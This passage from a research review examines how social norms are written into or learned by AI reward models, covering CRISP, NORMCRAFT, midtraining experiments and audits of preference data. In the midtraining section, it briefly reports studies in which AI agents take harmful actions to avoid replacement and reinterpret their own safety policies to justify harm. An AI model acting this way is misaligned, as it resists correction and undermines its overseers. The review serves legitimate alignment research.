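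No one has yet demonstrated the step from a moral graph to a reward model's scores. The closest example is *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Llama 3.1 from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which also developed the moral graph. The institute trained the model on explicit values by fine-tuning it on synthetic conversations about them, partly with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

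That step could also lose the reasons. If the winning value only helps raters choose between two answers, the reward model learns from the choices alone, as it did with the written principles in Constitutional AI. Developers could avoid this by giving the reward model the values card as an input, so that it computes $r(x, y, v)$ for prompt $x$, answer $y$ and card $v$. They could then change the card and check whether the scores change as they should.

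The penalty in the Markov games is already part of a reward, but it depends on a list of 68 rules about apples and dirt. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could propose norms in plain language and judge whether behavior complies with them. The LLM judges would add their own errors, which is a concern because the learner already accepts two false norms for every real one.

Other researchers reward the reasoning itself. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on Tennant's prisoner's dilemma experiments but replaces the moral reward for actions with a score for reasoning:

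$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \beta\, R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The first term is the payoff from the game. For the second, an LLM judge scores the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, considering whether it is consistent with duty-based ethics and supports the action. This is more demanding than An and Du's keyword counting, but the researchers did not check the judge against human moral judgments.

Training a model to score well on reasoning may also fail to produce good reasons. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small language model on 156 dilemmas drawn from literature. The rewards for moral argument came from the model itself. The model became more decisive but also easily swayed. A chatbot trained this way could defend the clinic's queue norm eloquently and then drop it when a patient pushed back.

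### Cost, hidden commitments and the interviewer

The most practical objection is that interviews take a lot of time and computation. At the median time of 15 minutes each, 500 interviews take about 125 hours, and each one uses roughly 35,000 tokens. In the time one interview takes, the raters in Christiano's robotics experiments could have made at least 180 comparisons. But developers can reuse a values card for many requests, whereas a comparison covers only one pair of outputs. Levine and colleagues make a similar point about rules, which let a system store the result of a demanding negotiation and apply it with little effort. Nobody has yet measured whether an hour of interviews improves a reward model more than an hour of ratings.

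Another objection is that thick models are less neutral than they appear. Moral Graph Elicitation does not accept a rule as a value, so its chatbot interviewer has to look for a value behind the rule. One participant answered the abortion request by citing the commandment against killing. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that helping people follow other religions would violate her own faith, and finally accepted the card, saying "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The card in the published transcript does not include that restriction. The method had turned her claim about what is true for everyone into respect for each person's beliefs, a more liberal position than hers.

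Contractualism also requires someone to decide who counts as an affected party and what happens if the parties don't agree, and either decision can change the result. In a dispute over abortion, for example, much of the disagreement is about whether the fetus is a party.

Edelman and colleagues reply that preference models also have commitments, but that these are unstated. The trial offers some support, since 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and those whose first answers sounded ideological felt no less well represented than the rest. The reply answers the charge of concealment better than the charge of bias, because a fully public format can still fit some moral outlooks better than others.

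The moral graph also depends heavily on GPT-4, which conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, helped merge similar ones and wrote the stories that participants judged. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator feels "exhausted and uninspired" while relying on discipline, then discovers a passion for astronomy. A reader might approve of that change because of how GPT-4 told the story. Participants could edit their cards and reject the stories, and 95 percent said that the merged card they received represented them well, but that figure doesn't cover the stories, which determine the arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed. A more direct check would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions, from discipline to curiosity and from curiosity to discipline, and keep an arrow only if participants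 favor the same value in both cases.

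## Do written norms generalise better in direct comparisons?

Several studies from 2026 compare written norms with learned ones. Written norms tend to help when the training data don't determine what a model should do. But models fitted to people's judgments predict those judgments better than written criteria do. None of these comparisons varies only the form of a norm, so it is hard to say how much of any difference comes from writing it down.

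### A written norm inside a learned reward

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained a reward model on customs that the prompt never mentions. They collected 1,636 cultural norms from three existing datasets and had language models turn them into 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures. Each scenario ends with a practical question and leaves the norm unstated. To check each scenario, one model answered the question without seeing the norm, and a second compared the answer with the norm and looked for wording in the scenario that gave the norm away. Other models rewrote the scenarios that failed, and the researchers dropped any that still failed after five rounds. This filtering keeps the scenarios clear, but it removes norms that a current language model cannot infer, which may be the ones where training matters most.

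The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the written norm and had it score many candidate answers to each scenario from 1 to 5. They converted the scores into pairs and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model takes the culture, scenario, question and answer as input, but not the norm, so it has to learn the norm from the pairs.

A separate model, the norm grounding supervisor, brings the written norm into the reward too. It reads the norm, the answer and a short rationale that the policy gives for it, and estimates the probability that the response is grounded in the norm. The combined reward is

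$$r_{\text{total}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{learned}} - \mu}{s}\right) + \lambda\, p(\text{grounded})$$

Here $\mu$ is the median learned score, $s$ measures how widely the scores spread, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first term is 0.73 for answer A and 0.65 for answer B, while the probability of grounding is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. A scores higher when $\lambda = 0$, but B scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.77, when $\lambda = 0.2$. The supervisor is used only during training, so the finished policy has to recognize the norm without it.

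Yuan and colleagues trained three policies and evaluated them on three tests. Their own test, NormCompass, has 222 scenarios based on norms absent from training. The two external tests are CultureForest, which requires open-ended answers, and CulShield, which has yes-or-no questions about customs.

| Test | Policy | Before training | Learned reward | Learned reward plus norm supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
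| NormCompass (1 to 5) | Qwen3-4B | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| CultureForest | Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |
| CulShield | Qwen3-4B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 77.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 69.6 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

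On NormCompass, most of the improvement came from the learned reward, which added 0.42 points for Qwen3-4B. The supervisor added another 0.17. If two policies' scores on the same scenario typically differ by about a point in either direction, 222 scenarios give a margin of error of about 0.13. On that assumption, the supervisor's gain for Qwen3-4B is probably real, but its gains of 0.06 and 0.07 for the other two policies could be due to chance.

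For Qwen3-8B, adding the supervisor lowered the CultureForest score. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to output formatting, and their appendix supports this. The policy had to return its answer in a fixed format, and anything else scored zero. Among correctly formatted answers, the score was 61.2 with the supervisor and 60.9 without it, a very small gain. Comparing these scores with the overall ones implies that about 4 percent of answers had formatting errors with the supervisor and about 1 percent without it, which explains the drop.

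In CulShield, the supervisor lowered the scores of two policies by 2.3 and 3.2 points. Formatting does not explain these drops, which are just as large among correctly formatted answers. Rewarding a policy for well-grounded rationales evidently does not always improve its knowledge of customs.

GPT-5.6 Sol also rated, from 0 to 2, how well each policy's rationale identified the relevant norm. Among valid responses, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 0.85 to 1.20 with the learned reward and to 1.27 with the supervisor. The learned reward produced most of the improvement seen with the supervisor, although its inputs included neither the norm nor the rationale. Rewarding appropriate answers was therefore enough to improve the policy's rationales.

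The supervisor may be more useful for preserving what a policy already does well. In scenarios where the original policy had clearly identified the norm, answer quality fell from 4.77 to 4.44 with the learned reward alone, but only to 4.63 with the supervisor. Part of both declines is a statistical artifact, since responses selected for being good tend to be followed by worse ones. Comparing the two trained policies avoids this problem. The policy trained with the supervisor scored 0.18 points higher in these scenarios, but only 0.09 points higher where the original policy had missed the norm.

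### Polite answers that break the norm

A reward model trained on general preferences may give a polite answer a high score regardless of what it recommends. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write three answers of similar length, tone and fluency to each of 100 scenarios. One followed the norm, one was generic and left out the decisive action, and one recommended the opposite action.

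One scenario concerns a farewell gift at a German workplace, where the custom is to open a gift on receiving it. The appropriate answer is to open it in front of the group, and the opposite answer is to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. General reward models scored the opposite answer higher, while the *CRISP* model scored the appropriate one higher. Across all the scenarios, general reward models were often good at telling appropriate answers from generic ones but much less reliable at telling them from opposite ones.

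The test set somewhat favors the *CRISP* model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and scored the answers, and the researchers kept only the 71 sets of answers that it ranked in the intended order. GPT-5.6 Sol had also labeled the training data, so the test partly measures how well the reward model reproduces GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments.

Another comparison in the study counts against written norms. The researchers built a reward from a small Llama model's scores for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. The Llama model could read the norm when scoring cultural fit, but Qwen3-4B still finished training with a NormCompass score of 3.08, below its starting point, and its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.5. Giving the judge the written norm was not enough, and the reason may have been that the judge was too weak to apply it or that the politeness score rewarded answers like the one about opening the gift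 in private.

### Writing the norm out for an unchanged model

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the answering model written norms at the time of use, without training it further. One language model, the norm generator, reads the user's request and writes down the norms that apply. A second model, the responder, uses the request and those norms to write an answer. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the written norm leads the responder to add advice on culturally suitable clothing. The method uses no reward model, so it tests whether written norms help an already trained model, not whether they improve a reward.

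The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter generator on 1,290 scenarios based on 610 norms. For many norms, they wrote one scenario in which the person has not yet acted, one in which the person follows the norm and one in which the person breaks it. The correct output is the same norm in all three cases. This teaches the generator to separate what people do from what others expect of them, which matters for any norm people sometimes break.

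For comparison, they also fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter responder on the same scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the norm and wrote a suitable answer to each scenario, and the responder learned to reproduce these answers without seeing the norm. The fine-tuned responder therefore has learned norms, but it learned them from Sonnet's answers rather than from ratings.

| Measure | Responder alone | Fine-tuned responder | Responder with written norms |
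|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWorld, coverage | 52.4% | 58.8% | 76.8% |
| SafeWorld, faithfulness | 31.7% | 39.1% | 53.2% |
| CultureBank, coverage | 81.3% | 78.7% | 81.6% |
| CultureBank, faithfulness | 17.2% | 34.9% | 28.1% |
| SOCIAL, accuracy | 94.0% | 83.5% | 97.7% |

SafeWorld and CultureBank contain questions about behavior in particular cultures, and each question has a reference norm. Coverage is the share of answers that make at least one claim matching the reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged across answers. If an answer makes four claims about norms and one matches, it counts as covered but scores 25 percent for faithfulness.

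Written norms do clearly better on SafeWorld. On CultureBank, they do worse than fine-tuning on faithfulness and only slightly better on coverage. The SOCIAL result provides little evidence about norms. SOCIAL is a multiple-choice test, and the fine-tuned responder did badly mainly because it had been trained on open-ended answers and often broke the required format.

Two people also rated answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system wrote each one. In their ratings, written norms beat fine-tuning by 18 percentage points on coverage, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 30. The lead on faithfulness was 9.2 points, but its interval included zero.

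The highest-scoring system in this check used a generator with no special training, only three examples in its prompt. It reached 75.0 percent coverage and 47.6 percent faithfulness, compared with 73.0 and 45.8 for the trained generator. These differences are well within the margin of error. The human ratings therefore support writing the norm out, but they don't show that a model needs special training to do it.

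Other results from the study help rule out simple explanations for the SafeWorld lead. The written-norm system uses an extra model, but a trained generator no larger than the responder still gave 73.1 percent coverage. Even a generator with 0.8 billion parameters gave 63.1 percent, more than fine-tuning did. A responder with 27 billion parameters and no written norms reached 65.4 percent. An extra reasoning step doesn't explain the lead either, since letting the original responder reason before answering gave 57.6 percent.

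Written norms still have two other advantages in this comparison. For 291 of the 483 SafeWorld questions, the generator's instructions asked which norm the described conduct violated, which revealed that it violated one. A fair comparison would need to include the same hint in the fine-tuned responder's prompt. The second advantage is that coverage measures whether an answer mentions the norm, and a model that has just read the norm is more likely to mention it. *CRISP* instead scores the action an answer recommends, which is closer to measuring whether the answer follows the norm.

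Written norms help less as models improve. Across five sizes of Qwen3.5 responder, the gain in SafeWorld coverage fell from 36.4 points for the smallest to 13.5 for the largest. On SOCIAL, the largest did slightly worse with written norms, falling from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Today's leading models are stronger than any of these responders, so they may gain even less.

### The same judgments, learned or written down

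A fairer comparison would use the same judgments in both forms. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, did this on a small scale with 65 survey questions for each of 18 countries. They used each country's most common answers as prompt examples, as fine-tuning data, or as material from which the model wrote a list of cultural norms to read before answering. They then tested the models on other questions from the same survey and scored, out of 100, how close their answers were to the country's.

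Fine-tuning beat written norms by 0.8 points on a model with 7 billion parameters, but written norms beat fine-tuning by 0.9 points on a model with 8 billion and by 2.0 on one with 14 billion. The researchers think written norms help more when a model reasons better. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models and the differences are small. Writing the norms also lets a model add information that isn't in the survey answers. When the largest model wrote norms from only the survey's topics, its score rose by 0.85 points, about a third of the full gain of 2.69.

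Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* and got the opposite result. They gathered 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories and jokes, decisions to accept papers, and prizes. For each of 42 tasks, they fitted one model to a text's scores on a set of written criteria and another to the text itself, usually with the criteria scores attached.

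They measured accuracy by the chance that a model scores a preferred text above one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture is

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{written}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured $0.165/0.292$, or about 57 percent, of the full model's gain over 0.5. Overall, written criteria captured at least 85 percent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humor, creative writing and peer review.

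The researchers checked several possible reasons the criteria might have been at a disadvantage. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised accuracy on short stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more would not raise it above 0.668. They also estimated that a perfect judge would add at most 0.031 to accuracy on any task. More flexible ways of combining the scores did not help. The full model did have one advantage, since it could use the criteria scores as well as the text.

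The gap also affects which text a model selects. When the two models chose different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the written-criteria model.

Written criteria captured the least when the judgments were community votes and the most when experts had picked winners. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people judging. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the idea that groups share some knowledge that nobody can fully put into words. Social norms rest on shared expectations, so writing them down may lose something similar. But a vote for a horror story also reflects taste, and none of the seven fields is about how people should treat each other.

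The study mostly tests new texts from the same communities, so it is good evidence that learned models capture more of a community's existing judgments. It does not settle whether they would still be ahead in situations the community has not yet judged.

### When the training data are ambiguous

When ratings don't determine which of two norms matters more, as in the clinic example, a model keeps its initial leaning, which a written document could change. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on synthetic documents about a set of principles before fine-tuning it on examples of behavior.

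Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents attributing these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other had read documents attributing them to a liking for American things. Each copy generalised according to the explanation it had read. The first preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

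The researchers also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent this. Documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent.

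A third experiment compared ways of expanding five rules while keeping the amount of training text equal. With the bare rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed subrules lowered this to 12 percent, and adding the reasons behind the rules lowered it to 2 percent. This is some of the best evidence that reasons help a written norm generalise, although the rules were about an AI agent's conduct rather than everyday social norms.

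*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found that the effect is easy to undo. Its models assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of fairness rules or maximize profit. One model read 190 million tokens about the charter, followed by 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later favored different ships, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit. The model now followed the charter 13 percent of the time, though it still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

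As in the clinic example, the result depends on how many examples set one motive against the other. When there are none, a written norm can determine which motive the model learns by changing its initial leaning, but a few contrary examples may outweigh the norm.

Models generalised only weakly to rules that were covered in their training documents but left out of fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without examples of anyone following them.

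The training method mattered too. In another model, text about the charter raised compliance by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8 when they used reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. Neither of these two studies used a learned reward model, but the smaller gain suggests that written norms may help less in reward-based training.

### What the comparisons mix together

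The written and learned versions in these studies usually differ in several ways at once, including label quality. The *CRISP* reward model beat general ones partly because its labels came from a judge that had read the relevant norm. The reward model itself never saw the norm, so this part of its advantage came from informed labels.

The quality of the written text matters as much as its presence. *C2* (2026) changed only the rubric that the judging model read. For one judge, a good rubric raised accuracy from 61.0 to 74.7 percent, a bad one lowered it to 49.3, and a randomly chosen one left it almost unchanged at 62.4. *RubricBench* (2026) found that rubrics written by models remain worse than ones written by people, even when the models get more computation. A study may therefore find no benefit from written norms because it used poor ones.

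Methods that use written norms often also use a larger model or more computation. The *CRISP* supervisor is an extra eight-billion-parameter model trained on its own 16,545 examples. In the cultural test that Zhang and colleagues built for reward models, LLM judges took seven of the top ten places, but the leading judge has 235 billion parameters, while the best model with a scoring head has 27 billion. A judge closer to that model's size, with 32 billion parameters, scored slightly lower than it did. Unequal training data similarly complicated Gaebler's comparison of a rubric with black-box rewards.

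A further difficulty is that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled the *CRISP* training data and scored NormCompass. In a check on 100 answers, it agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but the raters had also read the norm. The check therefore shows that the model applies a given norm much as people do, but not that people from the relevant culture would accept the norm or the answer.

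Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five judges, and the results varied substantially. A difference in results between written and learned norms could therefore come from the judges used. *NORMCRAFT* is stronger on this point because Claude wrote its training data and an OpenAI model scored the tests.

### An experiment that would separate them

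A better experiment would fit four reward models of the same size, using the same scenarios, candidate answers and base model for each.

| Version | What the raters read | What the reward model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratings | Scenario and answers | Scenario and answer |
| Informed ratings | Scenario, answers and norm | Scenario and answer |
| Written norm | Scenario, answers and norm | Scenario, answer and norm |
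| Padding | Scenario, answers and norm | Scenario, answer and an unrelated norm of equal length |

Comparing plain with informed ratings would measure the effect of better labels, and comparing informed ratings with the written norm would measure what the text adds when the labels are the same. The padding version would show whether any extra text, and the computation used to read it, has the same effect as the norm. A fifth version could use norms that a model writes for itself, since developers will not have the right norm ready for every situation.

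The researchers would then train a policy with each reward model, using the same number of steps and repeating each over several runs. They would test all the policies without showing them any norm. Suppose the training included the custom of opening a gift at once at a German office farewell. One test would move the custom to a birthday dinner. Another would add an exception, such as a giver who asks the recipient not to open the gift until her birthday. A third would use customs absent from the training.

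People from the cultures concerned should judge the answers without reading the norms. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) offers a useful example for automatic scoring. It changed only the reward, keeping the algorithm, base model, data and computation fixed. Its judges had no access to the training rubric, and one came from a different model family. If scores vary as much as assumed earlier, about 1,500 test scenarios would reduce the margin of error to 0.05 points.

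If informed ratings do as well as the written norm in unfamiliar situations, the benefit of writing norms down comes from better labels, and developers can keep an ordinary reward model. If the written norm does better than informed ratings and the padding does not, the text itself helps. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with 2 percent of the labels reversed, because the charter results suggest that an advantage found with clean data may disappear after a few contrary examples.

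## Which is easier to audit, learned norms or written ones?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, developers can't rely on either route to generalize well, so they need to check what a particular system has learned. Auditors try to establish which norms a dataset or model rewards. They can examine the preference data, the reward model or the policy, and a norm present at one stage may be missing at the next.

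| What the audit examines | Question for the clinic | What can go wrong at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Do raters choose answers that respect the queue? | The reward model learns something that merely accompanies the norm |
| Reward model | Do answers that respect the queue score higher? | The policy finds another way to score well |
| Policy | Does the chatbot respect the queue? | Patients make requests that the auditors never tried |

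An auditor can read a written norm before any testing starts. How useful this is depends on how closely the later training stages follow the text.

### Which values appear in the data?

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of preference data, started from a list of values. The team built the list by searching nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on human values and grouping the papers' themes into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned a category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a small language model on these labels and used it to categorize all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of the model's labels and found 84 percent correct.

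| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and human or animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain too little about justice to cover its many aspects. In HH-RLHF, the 1.76 percent of chosen texts about justice still amounts to about 3,000 texts, but nobody knows how many of them are just answers paired with unjust ones.

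The shares measure how often each subject comes up, not which values raters favor. In HH-RLHF, they are almost identical for chosen and rejected texts, partly because the two texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the last reply. The model also read at most 128 tokens of each text, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the last reply. For WebGPT, the researchers used the first of the two answers whether or not raters preferred it, and for Alpaca they used the single answer to each instruction. Reading the texts by hand revealed more about norms. In one chosen HH-RLHF text, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chatbot suggested redefining the word "woman".

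Subject matter can also distort an audit that looks for a single norm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined preference datasets for sycophancy and found that HH-RLHF consists mainly of factual conversations, while the Community dataset has more about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, more users make invalid claims. If raters reward agreement more often in one dataset than in another, the difference may come from the conversations rather than the raters' norms.

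### Recovering principles from choices

Constitutional AI uses principles to produce comparisons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start with existing comparisons and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them.

Their method has five steps. A language model reads each comparison with the rater's choice and proposes principles that might explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method then groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. Next, a language model applies each of these principles to every comparison and records which answer it favors, or that it is irrelevant. The last step discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10 percent of comparisons, and ranks the rest by the number of choices they match minus the number they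 contradict.

For example, the researchers tested some principles on 648 comparisons from the AlpacaEval dataset. A principle favoring numbered lists applied to about 79 comparisons and matched the raters' choice in 73 percent of them, for a net score of 37. A principle favoring overly long answers applied to about 521 but matched the raters' choice in only 52 percent, for a net score of 23.

Ordinary preferences are a poor test of the method because a language model can usually predict them without principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice in AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed choices without principles, and with 66 percent of new ones when it was given principles recovered from 65 reversed comparisons. When they repeated the test with the full dataset, the figures were 34 and 61 percent.

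The 10 percent cutoff keeps the list general, but it would leave out many social norms. If queue-jumping came up in 2 percent of the clinic's comparisons, the method would drop the queue norm even if raters applied it every time. An auditor looking for norms should lower the cutoff or run the method separately on the conversations where a norm could apply.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses these differences as a few active features. It learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Finally,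 they use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

The first two stages don't use the raters' choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between answers that a dataset could show raters' opinions about. If both answers in every pair respect the clinic's queue, no number of ratings will show whether raters care about it. Raters for PRISM and Community had the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers often differ in whether the chatbot engages with a topic such as abortion, while Community's differ more in the content of the advice. This is probably because PRISM drew on 21 chatbots, whereas Community had one chatbot write four answers with diverse values. Developers can check which preferences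 a dataset could measure before they pay for any ratings.

The last stage finds the preferences that raters express through their choices.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
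| Community | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Chatbot Arena's users mostly voted against refusals, even when the other answer was unsafe, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers who combine the two datasets therefore train on opposing norms.

The readable features predict choices less well than an ordinary reward model. They averaged 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On average, they captured 67 percent of the reward model's gain over guessing. The remaining third may include norms for which the auditor has no description to read.

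### Why a predictive principle may not be the reason

Movva and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the result on sustainability than a dislike of environmentalism among Community's raters. In the conversations, the users hadn't asked about the environment, so answers that emphasized it were often beside the point. The result looks like evidence of a political bias against environmentalism, but 75 percent of the raters place themselves in the political center or on the left.

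The raters were probably penalizing irrelevance, but a reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability and then mark down a good answer to someone who wants a low-carbon holiday. The pattern therefore matters to developers even if no rater intended it. Findeis and colleagues similarly note that several different lists of recovered principles may reproduce the same choices equally well, and that none of them has to describe what the raters were thinking.

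Community includes some raters' explanations of their choices, which offer a partial check on the features. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that many of the features reflect reasons people would give, although people are not always good at explaining their choices.

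Changing the data gives stronger evidence about what the reward model learns. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena comparisons in which raters had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. On a safety test where guessing gets 25 percent, a reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9 percent, and one trained on the altered data scored 46.2 percent. The other scores barely changed. The reversed comparisons had clearly caused much of the original model's unsafe behavior, whatever the raters' reasons for their choices.

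### Does the reward model agree with its own data?

The exhaustive token search described earlier finds a reward model's leanings without using its training data. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead check a reward model against the choices it was meant to learn. They studied two versions of an open-source reward model, one from before training on HH-RLHF and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets, while the others included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's score:

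$$r = \alpha + \sum_{\tau} \beta_{\tau}\, t_{\tau} + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_\tau$ is 1 if the answer has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is a baseline for the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the features don't explain. Training on HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so on average the reward model moved toward the intended norms.

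The results for individual pairs look worse. In this table, the reward model is "right" if it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose.

| Before and after training | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

After training, the reward model still ranked 26 percent of pairs differently from the raters, including 8 percent that it had ranked correctly before. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but some of it is unavoidable because raters disagree with each other. If 75 percent of raters would choose the better answer in each pair, a reward model that always ranked that answer higher would still differ from about a quarter of the recorded choices. To find this limit, auditors need several people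 to rate the same pairs.

Revel and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to noisy data. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73 percent of pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness, and where the reward model stayed wrong, GPT-4 Turbo's labels usually differed from the rater's too. They suggest that the two models share an understanding of these values that sometimes differs from the raters'. This agreement should both reassure and worry an auditor, since two language models may agree against a rater because neither has learned the norm she was applying.

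The reward model was also sensitive to tone. The researchers had a language model reword a random 1 percent of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74 to 71 percent, and errors became more likely when the chosen answer lost its positive tone or the rejected answer gained one.

### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's score does not show how the model computed it. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine the internal representation from which the model calculates the score. They leave the model unchanged and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict one property from that representation. Their benchmark has probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that property.

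The best eight-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6 percent on the easier version of the benchmark, compared with 75.2 percent for a baseline built on the same Llama model. No model did best on every property. Some of the scores are misleadingly high, though. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9 percent on complexity, which suggests that their probes mostly gave the same answer for every text.

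Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every property, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the policy's answers beat the untrained version's. But more data probably improves both figures, so this doesn't show that probes can identify which reward model will teach a particular norm best.

The main weakness of probes is that they can find information that the reward model doesn't use. In the ETHICS experiment, for example, a probe might have found the moral distinction in INF-ORM-70B under both prompts, although the model's scores reflected it under only one.

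Probes can still help an auditor spot unfamiliar answers. Huo and colleagues measured how far each answer's representation lay from the typical examples of all six properties, and left the most distant answers out of training. The resulting policy won 62.5 percent of comparisons, against 57.3 percent with ordinary training and 54.3 percent when the researchers left out the same number of answers at random. The reward model's scores seem less reliable for answers unlike any the auditors have examined.

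Other researchers look for features without choosing in advance which properties to find. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score depends on features with readable descriptions. GPT-4o writes each description after reading texts that activate the feature. One feature covers privacy, respect and responsible communication, and tends to be active in answers that people prefer. Such a feature is more informative than a single score, but it combines several norms, and an answer can follow one while breaking another, as when a chatbot politely reveals a patient's diagnosis.

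*SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers. On a test of truthfulness, four of its ten strongest features concern whether statements are correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another of the ten, described as "Concluding or summarizing statements", has no obvious connection to truth and might be a shortcut.

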